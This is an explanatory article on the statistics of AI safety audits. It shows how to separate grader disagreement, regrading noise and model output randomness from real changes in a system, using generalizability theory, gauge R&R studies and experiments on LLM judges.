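# Separating auditor disagreement from model randomness in audits of AI systems

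## What an audit score is made of

An audit of a generative AI system tests how the system behaves, such as how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice or answers medical questions correctly. The auditor, usually an outside person or organisation, queries the system, arranges the grading of its outputs and reports a result. No auditor can inspect every answer a system might give, so an audit uses a sample of outputs and summarises their grades in a score, such as the percentage that are unsafe.

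Two audits of the same system often produce different scores. The graders may have applied different standards, the system may by chance have given worse answers in one audit, or the provider may have changed something between audits. A regulator who can't tell these causes apart may blame the model for a grader's strictness or dismiss a real decline as chance. Auditors also have few settled methods to rely on. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes consistent practices for reproducible evaluation as only beginning to emerge.

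### From prompt to score

NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government testing bodies, describes the usual steps for testing capability, and a safety audit follows much the same steps. The auditor chooses test items, words them as prompts, sends each prompt to the system one or more times and stores the outputs. A grader then scores each output, often against a rubric, which is a written description of what each score requires. Finally, the auditor chooses how to combine the scores into one figure, and this choice can change the result. If every output has a 10% chance of being unsafe, an auditor who sends each prompt five times and averages the results will report about 10%, while an auditor who counts a prompt as failed when any of its five outputs is unsafe will report about 41%.

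The outputs vary because a large language model (LLM) generates text partly at random. It produces one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. At each step the model computes a raw score for every token it knows. Software converts these scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to them, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. Pozo Ramos explains in *temperature* that the software divides the raw scores by the temperature before converting them. For example, if there are only two possible tokens, with raw scores of 2 and 1, the higher-scoring token has a 73% chance of being drawn at temperature 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. If one of these tokens begins a refusal and the other begins a set of dangerous instructions, a single draw determines whether the output is safe.

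Auditors can make outputs more repeatable by setting the temperature to zero, but some variation remains from causes such as the way a provider batches requests, according to NAAIMES. Several of the newest models no longer allow this setting. Anthropic rejects any temperature other than 1.0 on models released after Claude Opus 4.6, according to Pozo Ramos, and OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra, released in September, as not supporting custom values. Auditors of such models have to accept the randomness, but they can estimate it by sending the same prompt several times.

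Most auditors reach a system through an endpoint, the address and model name at which the provider accepts queries, and they cannot see much of what is behind it. Some names stand for a snapshot, a model version that the provider offers as fixed, traditionally with a date in its name. Others are pointers, which the provider can redirect to a different model. OpenAI replaced the model behind the name "chat-latest" at least four times between late June and late November 2026. A snapshot is safer, but it does not fix everything. Under the policy in Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) stay the same for the life of a model ID, but the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them can change, which occasionally shifts behaviour a little. An audit through an endpoint therefore tests the whole serving configuration,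 which is everything between a request and its output: weights, system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's text), filters, settings, software, hardware and routing.

A grader assigns a score to an output. It can be a person, a program that compares the output with an answer key, or an LLM judge, which is a large language model used as a grader. LLM judges are cheap enough to score thousands of open-ended answers, and NAAIMES advises auditors to check them against human judgements on a representative sample. Like the system under audit, an LLM judge samples its verdict token by token, so it may mark the same output safe on one run and unsafe on the next. It also usually sits behind its own endpoint, which can change too.

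### Seven sources of difference

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter, opens with an example in which a colleague reruns yesterday's evaluation of the same ten language models and the top two swap places. Small differences in procedure are enough to cause this. Over longer periods the models themselves may also change, making seven possible sources of a difference in total.

An audit begins with the choice of prompts. Auditors test only a sample of the things people might ask, and a different sample would give a different score. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider set of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized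 accuracy. Using more prompts reduces the error that comes from sampling them. Two auditors who use identical prompts remove that error from their comparison, although the prompts they share may still be unrepresentative.

Output variance is how much the true quality of outputs varies when the same prompt is sent repeatedly to an unchanged system. It can differ greatly between tests with the same average score. NIST describes two reasoning tasks on which a group of models scored roughly 83%: word problems about small tables of data, and judgements on whether logical arguments are valid. The models' results on any single table problem were fairly consistent, but some table problems were much harder than others. On the logic task, results varied more within each question and less between questions. Output variance affects the audit score less as the auditor sends each prompt more times or adds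 more prompts, because chance highs and lows tend to cancel out.

Grading contributes three sources of variation to an audit score. Regrading noise is how much one grader's score varies when the grader scores the same output again. Grader offset is a steady tendency to score higher or lower than other graders across all items. Grader-by-item disagreement is the disagreement about particular items that remains after removing the offsets. Two graders might each mark 15% of outputs unsafe, and so have no offset between them, while one objects to drug doses and the other to lock-picking. Grading more outputs, or grading the same outputs repeatedly, averages out regrading noise. Grader-by-item disagreement also tends to average out of the summary score as items accumulate, but it still fully affects the verdict on any particular output. More outputs don't reduce an offset. A grader who is 7 points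 too strict on a hundred outputs is 7 points too strict on a million, and only recalibrating the grader or adding other graders will help. Stanford AIMS Lab writes that "adding items does nothing if the problem is rater disagreement", which is true of the offset but too strong for the rest.

The system itself can also change. In a version change, the provider puts a new model in service, and either the name or a public notice shows it. A hidden change is a change in the serving configuration that the provider does not announce and the model name does not show. Providers also announce some changes to existing models without renaming them. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) record on 3 November that text from three existing models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, carries a watermark. An auditor who reads such notes can date the change. Providers also find faults after release.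 In September, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug in two models, kept their names, and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. Drift is any change over time in the behaviour of a system or a grader. A larger sample measures drift more exactly but does not reduce it, and if the sample takes weeks to collect, the provider has more time to change something partway through.

Because some errors shrink with more data and others stay, the margins of error that auditors publish can become less reliable as the sample grows. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, used data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two models. Messing computed ordinary 95% confidence intervals from the scores of one LLM judge using one wording of the grading prompt, and checked how often they contained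 the average over three judges and five wordings. They did so reasonably often with 100 comparisons but only 78% of the time with 2,000, because the extra data had narrowed the interval around the result of one particular judge and wording.

The graders' share of the error depends on the task. In a safety test with 141 outputs and three LLM judges, Messing attributed 43.8% of the variance in the summary score to the choice of judge and another 16.7% to item-by-judge disagreement. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that needs only an answer key, differences between questions within the same subject category made up 72.2%, so adding questions is worthwhile there. *CyclicJudge* (2026) reports that judge offsets made up over 94% of the variance in benchmark scores at the study's default setting. Such a figure partly reflects the size of the test, because adding items shrinks the other sources of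 variance and so raises the offsets' share.

### Two auditors and one exchange of transcripts

Suppose auditors A and B each send the same 100 prompts once to the same endpoint, a week apart. A marks 12 of its 100 outputs unsafe, and B marks 20 of its 100.

These two numbers don't show where the 8 points come from. Using the same prompts rules out only the choice of prompts. B's grader may be stricter, the provider may have changed something during the week, or B may have received worse outputs by chance. If all the prompts carry about the same risk, chance in the outputs alone gives the gap between two such runs a standard deviation of about 5 points, so a gap of 8 is unremarkable. Chance produces a much smaller gap if a few prompts nearly always fail and the rest almost never do, but neither auditor can know whether this is the case with one output per prompt. Each grader has scored only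 its own auditor's outputs, so the scores can't separate a difference between the graders from a difference between the outputs.

The remedy requires no further queries if both auditors kept their records. NAAIMES recommends keeping full logs of the system's outputs and the LLM judge's assessments. A and B swap transcripts, with the earlier verdicts removed, and each grades the other's outputs. A marks 13 of B's outputs unsafe, and B marks 19 of A's.

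| Outputs marked unsafe, of 100 | A's outputs | B's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Graded by A | 12 | 13 |
| Graded by B | 19 | 20 |

Each column compares the two graders on the same outputs, and B marks 7 more than A in both columns. Each row shows one grader's marks on both sets of outputs, and B's outputs get 1 more mark than A's. So the graders account for about 7 of the 8 points and the outputs for about 1. Statisticians call this a crossed design because every grader scores every output. In a nested design, each item belongs to only one group. If A sent each prompt five times, the outputs would be nested inside prompts, because the third answer to a question about medicines doesn't correspond to any particular answer to a question about locks.

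The 7-point difference reflects both the grader and the rubric, so if A and B wrote separate rubrics, it may come from the wording. Comparing grades on individual outputs shows whether the graders differ in strictness or in what they object to, which the totals can't show. If all 12 outputs that A marked are among the 19 that B marked, the graders disagree on 7 outputs, and B is stricter. If they marked only 5 of the same outputs, they disagree on 21, though the totals are unchanged. Messing suggests recalibrating or removing a grader with a large offset in the first case, and reviewing the specific items with large item-by-judge disagreement in the second. Having each grader score some outputs twice would show how much of the disagreement comes from graders' own inconsistency. Determining which grader is right requires outputs whose correct grades are known independently.

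The remaining point may be chance in the outputs, regrading noise or a change in the system. A lucky run for B could leave the same small gap even if the system had become 5 points worse, so the gap doesn't show that the system stayed the same all week. The auditors would have had to send each prompt several times in both weeks to separate change from chance.

### What to hold fixed and what to repeat

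Studies of these questions can seem to contradict each other when they have only repeated different things. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) reports that generating new responses from the system produced 1.6 to 3.1 times as much variance as rerunning the grading, and recommends spending the budget on more responses. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, points to the judges instead, because scores for the same output spread two to four times as widely across three judges as across ten runs of one judge. But *Office Comprehension Benchmark* reran a fixed panel of judges, so its result could not show a consistent difference between that panel and another.

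Percentages of variance do not transfer from one study to another, because each study's total includes only what that study allowed to vary. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) attributes 44.7% of the variance in single scores to inconsistency when LLM judges score the same question repeatedly. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller, Hanel and colleagues, 2026) attributes 10 to 34% of the variance in creative answers to variation within a single model. Each figure is a variance component, the part of the total variance in scores that is due to one named source.

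| Design | Held fixed | Repeated | Source an auditor can measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grader scores the same outputs again | Outputs, grader | Grading | Regrading noise |
| Several graders score the same outputs, several times each | Outputs | Graders and gradings | Grader offset, grader-by-item disagreement and regrading noise, each separately |
| Same prompts sent again, each output graded once | Prompts, system, grader | Outputs | Output variance and regrading noise, mixed |
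| Same prompts sent again, each output graded several times | Prompts, system, grader | Outputs and gradings | Output variance, apart from regrading noise |
| New prompts from the same range of topics | System, grader | Prompts | Choice of prompts, mixed with output variance and regrading noise |
| Two auditors exchange transcripts | Prompts | Outputs and graders | Difference between graders, apart from difference between outputs |
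| Same prompts sent several times on each of several dates, with old outputs regraded | Prompts, model name | Dates, outputs and gradings | Change in the system, apart from chance and grader drift; a hidden change if no notice explains it |

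## Measurement theory: dividing the variance among its sources

Examiners who mark essays and engineers who check gauges had to separate sources of error long before anyone audited an AI system, and auditors can use their methods with few changes. The analyst repeats each part of a measurement, estimates how much that part makes the scores vary, and uses these estimates to predict how precise other designs would be.

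### From one error term to several

Classical test theory, the older approach to exam scores, treats a score as a true value plus an error, X = T + E. The true value is the average a student would get over many equivalent exams, and the error is the difference between a particular score and that average. If a student scores 62 on one essay exam and 70 on the next, the 8 points may come from easier questions or a kinder marker. A single error term combines both sources, so an examiner can't tell whether to set more questions or hire more markers.

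Generalizability theory splits the error by source. *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, a course from the US National Council on Measurement in Education, uses the notation X = T + E1 + E2 and so on. Each source, such as the questions or the markers, is called a facet. According to *Generalizability Theory References* (Brennan and Liao, 2020), most researchers date the theory to a 1972 monograph by Cronbach, Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam, although its origins arguably go back to the 1920s. Shavelson and Webb wrote a compact introduction in 1991, and Brennan wrote a more mathematical account in 2001.

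Analysts first run a generalizability study, or G study, to estimate a variance component for each facet and each interaction. An interaction is an effect that depends on a combination, such as a rater's harshness about poetry alone. They then use the components in a decision study, or D study, to predict the precision of designs they haven't tried. NCME gives the example of 100 students who each answer four writing prompts, with two raters marking every answer. The student-by-prompt component is 0.15 and the student-by-rater component is 0.04. With three prompts and two raters, the predicted error variance in the students' relative standing is 0.09. Doubling the prompts would reduce it to 0.055, while doubling the raters would reduce it to 0.07.

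### The same division in factories and courts

When two measurements differ, engineers similarly ask whether the parts differed or the people measuring them did. They answer this with a gauge repeatability and reproducibility study, or gauge R&R. According to JMP's *About the Gauge R&R Method* (2026), the engineer collects a random sample of parts that covers the full range of sizes, and several randomly chosen operators measure each part several times. ASTM's *Standard Guide for Measurement Systems Analysis (MSA)* (2010), an engineering standard since superseded, defines repeatability as the variation when one person measures one object repeatedly under the same conditions. Reproducibility is the variation among different people's averages for the same objects.

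Graders can score a stored output many times without altering it, just as inspectors can measure a machined part, so a gauge study is a good template for grading stored transcripts. But an audit needs an extra level for the variation between outputs, because the system produces a new output each time an auditor sends the same prompt.

*Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, applies the same division to professional judgement. *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, summarises the book's three types of noise. Level noise is variability in the average responses of different people, as when one judge gives longer sentences than another. Pattern noise is variability in their responses to specific cases. Occasion noise is variability in one person's responses to the same case, as when a radiologist reads the same mammogram differently on different days.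 Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that only about a quarter of a performance rating reflects the employee's performance and that the rest is noise.

| AI audits | Gauge studies | *Noise* |
|---|---|---|
| Regrading noise | Repeatability | Occasion noise |
| Grader offset | Reproducibility: differences between operators | Level noise |
| Grader-by-item disagreement | Operator-by-part interaction, often counted in reproducibility | Pattern noise |
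| Real differences between outputs | Part-to-part variation | Differences between cases |
| Grader drift | Lack of stability | No separate type |

NIST's *Measurement Process Characterization*, part of an engineering handbook, uses "reproducibility" for day-to-day variation and warns that national and international standards define the term in conflicting ways. An auditor who reports good reproducibility should therefore say whether the repeated measurements came from different graders, different days or both.

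None of these components measures whether the graders are right. Kahneman explained to Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'* that bias is the average of the errors and noise is their variability. The mean squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance of the errors. If every grader overlooks the same dangerous instruction, they agree perfectly and the noise is zero, but the audit is still wrong.

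### A model for one score

Suppose that graders score the safety of each output from 1 to 5. An auditor can write each score as a sum of seven parts:

score = overall mean + prompt + output + grader + prompt-by-grader + output-by-grader + regrading

The overall mean, which the auditor wants to know, is the system's average score across all the prompts, outputs and graders the audit could have included. The prompt effect is how much better or worse the system does on one prompt than on average. The output effect is how much one output differs in quality from the system's typical answer to that prompt, and its variance is the output variance. The grader effect is the grader's offset.

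Grader-by-item disagreement has two parts here. One is a prompt-by-grader effect, as when a grader who objects to any mention of drug doses marks down every answer to certain prompts. The other is an output-by-grader effect, as when a grader misses a warning in the last line of one answer and would miss it again on rereading. The remaining variance is regrading noise.

The model extends the one that engineers use. SAS's *Gauge Repeatability and Reproducibility Analysis* gives a measurement as a constant plus a part, an operator, a part-by-operator interaction and an error, and treats these effects as independent with means of zero. The audit model replaces the part with two levels, because outputs are nested inside prompts. Independence makes the variances add up:

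σ²(score) = σ²(prompt) + σ²(output) + σ²(grader) + σ²(prompt-by-grader) + σ²(output-by-grader) + σ²(regrading)

If these components are 0.60, 0.20, 0.10, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.10, in the same order, they add up to 1.20, so single scores have a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. ASTM's method estimates the regrading component from two measurements of each object by squaring the differences, adding them up and dividing by twice the number of objects. If a grader scores 100 outputs twice and changes 20 of the scores by one point, the estimate is 20 divided by 200, or 0.10.

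### From mean squares to components

The other components take more work to estimate because each score combines several effects. Analysis of variance separates these effects using mean squares. A mean square measures how much a set of averages varies, scaled up to be comparable with the variance of single scores.

A gauge study posted on JMP Community, a forum for users of a statistics program, shows how to divide the variance. Three operators each measured ten parts three times. The repeated measurements of a part by the same operator had an average variance of 0.198, which is the repeatability component. The mean square for the operator-by-part interaction was 0.497. Repeatability contributes about 0.198 of this, and the rest is three times the interaction component, because each operator measured each part three times. The interaction component is therefore (0.497 − 0.198) / 3, or about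 0.100. The mean square for parts was 311.2. Subtracting 0.497 and dividing by nine, the number of measurements of each part, gives a component of 34.5. The parts therefore account for over 99% of the variance, and the measuring process accounts for the rest.

An audit needs two more subtractions because of the extra level. Suppose an auditor sends 100 prompts twice each, and three graders score every output twice, for a total of 1,200 gradings. With the components in the example, the mean squares would on average be:

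| Mean square | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Regrading | 0.10 |
| Output-by-grader | 0.10 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.20 |
| Prompt-by-grader | 0.20 + 4 × 0.15 = 0.80 |
| Graders | 0.80 + 400 × 0.10 = 40.80 |
| Outputs within prompts | 0.20 + 6 × 0.20 = 1.40 |
| Prompts | 0.80 + 6 × 0.20 + 12 × 0.60 = 9.20 |

Each component's multiplier is the number of gradings that share the same value of that effect, which is 400 for a grader's offset and six for an output's quality. The auditor calculates the mean squares from the data and solves for the components. The grader component is (40.80 − 0.80) / 400, or 0.10, and the output component is (1.40 − 0.20) / 6, or 0.20. This arithmetic requires a balanced study, in which every prompt has the same number of outputs and every output the same number of gradings.

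### The variance of an audit's mean score

Once the components are known, an auditor can calculate the precision of any similar design. The average of n independent draws has 1/n of the variance of a single draw, so it is enough to count the independent draws of each effect. With p prompts, o outputs per prompt, g graders who score everything and r gradings of each output by each grader, the variance of the mean score is:

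σ²(prompt)/p + σ²(output)/(p·o) + σ²(grader)/g + σ²(prompt-by-grader)/(p·g) + σ²(output-by-grader)/(p·o·g) + σ²(regrading)/(p·o·g·r)

The square root of this sum is the standard error, the typical distance between the audit's mean score and the overall mean. Only adding graders reduces the grader term.

The table applies the formula to three designs with 100 prompts and one grading of each output by each grader.

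| Contribution to the variance | One output, one grader | Five outputs, one grader | One output, three graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.0060 | 0.0060 | 0.0060 |
| Output | 0.0020 | 0.0004 | 0.0020 |
| Grader | 0.1000 | 0.1000 | 0.0333 |
| Prompt-by-grader | 0.0015 | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
| Output-by-grader | 0.0005 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| Regrading | 0.0010 | 0.0002 | 0.0003 |
| Total | 0.1110 | 0.1082 | 0.0423 |
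| **Standard error** | **0.333** | **0.329** | **0.206** |
| Gradings needed | 100 | 500 | 300 |

Collecting five times as many outputs barely changes the standard error, while adding two graders reduces it by more than a third and requires fewer gradings. More prompts would not help much either, because with a single grader even an unlimited number would leave a standard error of 0.316. Graders have this much effect even though σ²(grader) is only a twelfth of the variance of a single score and half as large as σ²(output). An auditor should therefore not decide where to spend money from each component's share of the variance in single scores. If the three graders divide the 100 outputs among themselves, which is the idea behind the allocation rule in *CyclicJudge*, the standard error is about 0.211 with only 100 gradings.

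An auditor with one grader would not see this problem in the data. The usual estimate of the standard error is the standard deviation of the 100 scores divided by the square root of 100. In the example this gives about 0.105, less than a third of the real standard error, because an offset that affects all the scores equally doesn't make them vary. That is why Messing's confidence intervals from a single judge so often missed the average over several judges.

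Comparing two audits cancels out whatever they have in common. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which introduces the evalstats software package, therefore recommends reporting intervals for differences between systems on the same items. Suppose an auditor sends a system the same 100 prompts in two different weeks. If the same grader scores both sets of outputs and hasn't drifted, the effects of the prompts, the grader and the prompt-by-grader interaction all cancel, and the difference between the two means has a standard error of 0.084. If a different grader scores each set, the standard error is 0.458. A 0.3-point drop in the system's safety would be easy to detect with the same grader but not with different ones.

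### Coefficients of agreement and reliability

Researchers often report the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance that two scores have in common, instead of a standard error. When two graders each score the same output once, their scores share the prompt and output effects, which account for 0.80 of the total variance of 1.20 in the example, so the correlation is 0.67. For averages over three graders, it is 0.86. Some researchers leave the grader offsets out of the total because they care only about how graders order the outputs, which raises the figure for single graders from 0.67 to 0.73. An intraclass correlation is hard to interpret unless the researcher says which version it is.

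The ratio also depends on which outputs are graded. If the auditor had chosen prompts of similar difficulty, with a prompt component of 0.10 instead of 0.60, the same graders with the same errors would have an intraclass correlation of 0.43. This is one reason engineers choose parts across the full range of sizes. Auditors who want to test their graders should likewise include outputs ranging from clearly safe to clearly dangerous.

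The generalizability coefficient is a similar ratio for whatever the study compares, such as students or AI systems. It is the variance of their true averages divided by that variance plus the error variance. It counts only relative error, meaning errors that can change the ranking. A related ratio, the index of dependability, counts absolute error, which also includes errors that move everyone's score together. In NCME's writing exam, with three prompts and two raters, the generalizability coefficient is 0.74 and the index of dependability is 0.68. A regulator who ranks five chatbots can use the generalizability coefficient, because a strict grader who grades all five lowers their scores equally. A regulator who requires every chatbot to score at least 4 needs the index of dependability, because the strict grader could fail a safe system.

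*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) applied the theory to 22 benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and turns its outputs into actions. Rankings of complete agents, which treat the scaffold as part of the product, had reliability coefficients between 0.935 and 0.994. Rankings of the underlying models, which treat the scaffold as a source of error, had coefficients between 0.148 and 0.841. Even an infinite number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.097, because the tasks all ran through the same few scaffolds. The grader in an audit has the same role as the scaffold in the model rankings and limits reliability in the same way.

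### Fixed and random graders

The 0.333 in the example applies if the auditor's grader is one of many who might have done the work. Statisticians call such graders random. If every repetition of the audit would use the same graders, they are fixed, and their offsets no longer count as error. Whether to treat graders as random or fixed depends on what the auditor wants to claim, and the same data can support either treatment.

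Huebner, Skar and Huang, in *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory*, illustrate the difference with 419 texts by Norwegian schoolchildren, which two raters scored on eight scales such as vocabulary, organisation and spelling. The scales are fixed if they cover everything that matters about a text, and random if they are just one possible selection. Teachers of second-language learners, for example, would have chosen scales with more detail on grammar. Fixing the scales raises the estimated reliability but narrows the claim to those eight scales. In NCME's exam, fixing the three writing prompts raises the generalizability coefficient from 0.74 to 0.88 with no new data, because a student's particular strength on one prompt, which was error while the prompts were random, now counts as part of the ability being measured.

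For the audit in the example, the choice changes the best design as well as the standard error:

| Design, with 100 prompts | Graders random | Graders fixed |
|---|---|---|
| One output, one grader | 0.333 | 0.105 |
| Five outputs, one grader | 0.329 | 0.091 |
| One output, three graders | 0.206 | 0.095 |

With fixed graders, five outputs give a slightly smaller standard error than three graders. An auditor who fixes the graders can claim that these graders, using this rubric, would give the system about this score on prompts of this kind. That is enough for a regulator who has designated one LLM judge for all audits, or a company that compares this month's model with last month's, but it doesn't cover the score another auditor's graders would give. To predict that score, the auditor has to treat the graders as random and accept the larger standard error.

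Treating raters as random is justified only if they resemble a sample from some larger group. Three nurses from a pool of two hundred trained nurses clearly do. Three LLM judges that an auditor chose because they were the best available are harder to defend as a sample, especially if two come from the same company and are likely to make similar mistakes. Treating the judges as fixed has its own weakness, because a company may withdraw a judge's model, and then nobody can repeat the audit as defined.

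Prompts can also be treated as fixed or random. In NIST's terms, benchmark accuracy treats the questions as fixed, and generalized accuracy treats them as random. NIST's *New Report*, the announcement of its February 2026 guidance on statistical models, says that the usual standard error, which divides the standard deviation by the square root of the number of questions, is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy. In the audit with one output and one grader, the usual standard error of 0.105 includes the differences between prompts. If the grader and the prompts are both fixed, only the output, output-by-grader and regrading effects can change from one audit to the next, and the standard error is 0.059. The auditor needs at least two outputs per prompt to estimate this smaller standard error.

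### What a design cannot separate

An analyst can separate two effects only if the study repeats one while holding the other fixed. When a study has only one condition of some kind, such as one grader or one output per prompt, effects merge and no statistical method can separate them. NCME calls this "the problem of one", after a 2017 paper by Brennan. The table shows what an auditor would find in the example under different study designs.

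| Design | What the auditor can estimate |
|---|---|
| Several graders, two outputs per prompt, two gradings | All six components |
| Several graders, two outputs, one grading | Prompt 0.60; output 0.20; grader 0.10; prompt-by-grader 0.15; output-by-grader and regrading together 0.15 |
| Several graders, one output, two gradings | Prompt and output together 0.80; grader 0.10; both interactions together 0.20; regrading 0.10 |
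| Several graders, one output, one grading | Prompt and output together 0.80; grader 0.10; both interactions and regrading together 0.30 |
| One grader, two outputs, one grading | Prompt and prompt-by-grader together 0.75; output, output-by-grader and regrading together 0.35; grader offset invisible |

With only one output per prompt, output variance can't be separated from the prompt effect, so a poor score may mean that the system handles the prompt badly or that it gave one unlucky answer. If each grader grades each output only once, regrading noise can't be separated from the interactions, and a careless slip looks like a considered disagreement. A common way to measure a model's randomness is to have one grader score two outputs per prompt. An auditor who attributes all the variation between those two scores to the model would report an output variance of 0.35, when the real figure is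 0.20.

Merging the prompt and output components doesn't change the standard error for the design that produced the data. With one output for each of 100 prompts, both components are divided by 100, so the auditor needs only their sum. But an auditor who attributes the whole 0.80 to prompt variance when planning the next audit will conclude that extra outputs per prompt are useless, although they would reduce the quarter of it that comes from output variance.

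The same limit applies to time. An audit run on a single date observes the system in only one condition, so it can't measure how the system changes. Educational testers have long known that single-session studies overstate reliability. NCME notes that reliability estimates from one sitting of an exam are almost always at least as high as those from two sittings, because anything peculiar to the day affects all the answers together and is mistaken for ability.

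### Few graders and negative estimates

Studies with enough repetition to separate the components may still estimate some of them badly, usually because they have too few graders. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* sets a minimum of 15 items, below which its software reports no statistics, but a study with thousands of outputs can have only three graders. Such a study estimates the grader component from three averages. If the offsets follow a normal distribution, an estimate of 0.10 from three graders has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.03 to 4. With ten graders the interval is about 0.05 to 0.33, and with twenty about 0.06 to 0.21. Engineers have the same problem, and Minitab, which makes statistical software, warns that studies of the usual size may not estimate the components precisely.

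An auditor with three graders should therefore treat the 0.206 in the design comparison as a planning figure, because it assumes that σ²(grader) is known to be 0.10. An interval that allows for uncertainty about that variance would be much wider than the usual two standard errors on each side.

Small studies can also produce negative estimates by chance when the true variance component is small, even though a variance can't be negative. In the gauge study from JMP Community, the mean square was 0.147 for operators and 0.497 for the interaction. Subtracting the interaction mean square from the operator mean square and dividing by 30 gives an operator component of about −0.012, which the software reported as zero. NCME says that a larger sample may solve the problem and that analysts often set such estimates to zero.

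A zero of this kind doesn't prove that the operators agree. With only three operators, the data are roughly compatible with an operator component of 0.18, nearly as large as the repeatability component. Replacing negative estimates with zero also makes small components look larger on average across many studies, because it limits underestimates but not overestimates. An auditor who reports a zero should also report the upper end of its confidence interval.

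### Pass/fail scores and models that pool information

Many safety audits record only whether an output is safe or unsafe, which makes calculations based on mean squares less reliable. A pass/fail score with a probability P of failure has a variance of P(1 − P), which is 0.25 when half the outputs fail and about 0.01 when 1% do. All the variance components shrink as failures become rare, so a small output variance may only mean that the system seldom fails. If none of 100 outputs fail, the estimated variance and standard error are both zero, although a system that fails almost 3% of the time would have about a 1 in 20 chance of producing that result.

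Grader offsets also behave differently near 0% and 100%. A grader can't mark 7 points fewer outputs unsafe than a colleague who marks only 2%. Statisticians therefore model the log-odds of failure, the logarithm of P/(1 − P), which has no upper or lower limit, and add the effects of prompts and graders on that scale. A grader who is stricter by one unit of log-odds would raise a 50% failure rate to 73%, but a 2% rate only to about 5%. The same difference in strictness can therefore look serious or trivial, depending on the failure rate in the audit.

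Hardy and colleagues used a model of this kind because ordinary linear methods are particularly misleading near 0 and 1. But few agents in their data attempted the same task more than once, so the model could not separate an agent's particular strength on a task from luck on that attempt. For scores on a scale from 1 to 5, Stanford AIMS Lab describes a version with thresholds, which mark where each grader draws the line between adjacent scores, such as 3 and 4. A grader who never awards a 5 has a high top threshold, which keeps this habit from being counted as a difference in the outputs' quality.

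The mixed models in NIST's guidance, by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, also work on such a scale. The researchers fitted them to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. When their assumptions held, the mixed models gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from simple averages, with narrower confidence intervals. The mixed models also estimate each question's difficulty, which can reveal faulty questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the estimated difficulty for the language models was only weakly related to the level the question writers had assigned.

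Hierarchical Bayesian models start with a prior, a distribution of plausible values for each variance component, which the data then narrow. They also pool information across graders by pulling the estimate for a grader with few scores towards the average of the other graders, and they pull it less as that grader's scores accumulate. The variance estimates can't be negative, and each is a range of plausible values instead of a single number. Luettgau and colleagues (2025) built *HiBayES*, a framework of this kind for AI evaluations, including those with fewer than 20 data points. Hardy and colleagues needed pooling because each of the nine benchmarks in one of their two datasets had only two or three scaffolds. By fitting all nine benchmarks together, they could use a total of 13 scaffolds.

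If one group of graders scored only medical answers and another only legal ones, the data can't show whether the medical graders are stricter or the medical answers are worse. A Bayesian model will still produce an estimate for each, but the prior determines how the difference is divided between them. Hardy and colleagues therefore checked which models and scaffolds the benchmarks had in common before interpreting the results. An auditor can plan for this kind of overlap before grading begins by having every grader score at least some of the same outputs.

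## Experiments that grade the same output again

An auditor can store a system's outputs and have them graded many times. Because the outputs stay the same, any difference between two gradings of the same output comes from the grading.

### One judge, repeated

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had each of three open-weight LLM judges grade the same stored texts three times, with the same prompt and settings. In one task, the judges decided whether a summary was consistent with the news article it summarised. In another, from the MT-Bench benchmark, they picked the better of two chatbot conversations or declared a tie.

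The researchers measured each judge's agreement with itself using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters in safety audits because most outputs are safe, and two graders who each marked a random 6% of outputs unsafe would still agree on 89% of them. Researchers commonly ask for an alpha of at least 0.8, which none of the three judges reached on either task.

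| Judge | Self-agreement on summaries (alpha) | Self-agreement on conversations (alpha) | Accuracy of one run | Accuracy of majority of three runs | Accuracy with sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

The accuracy columns compare the judges' verdicts on summaries with human labels. Even Qwen3, the most consistent judge, gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the conversations. When the judges scored summaries from 1 to 5, the DeepSeek and Qwen models were fairly consistent about coherence and factual accuracy but not about fluency. Alpha, like an intraclass correlation, is lower when the texts vary little in quality.

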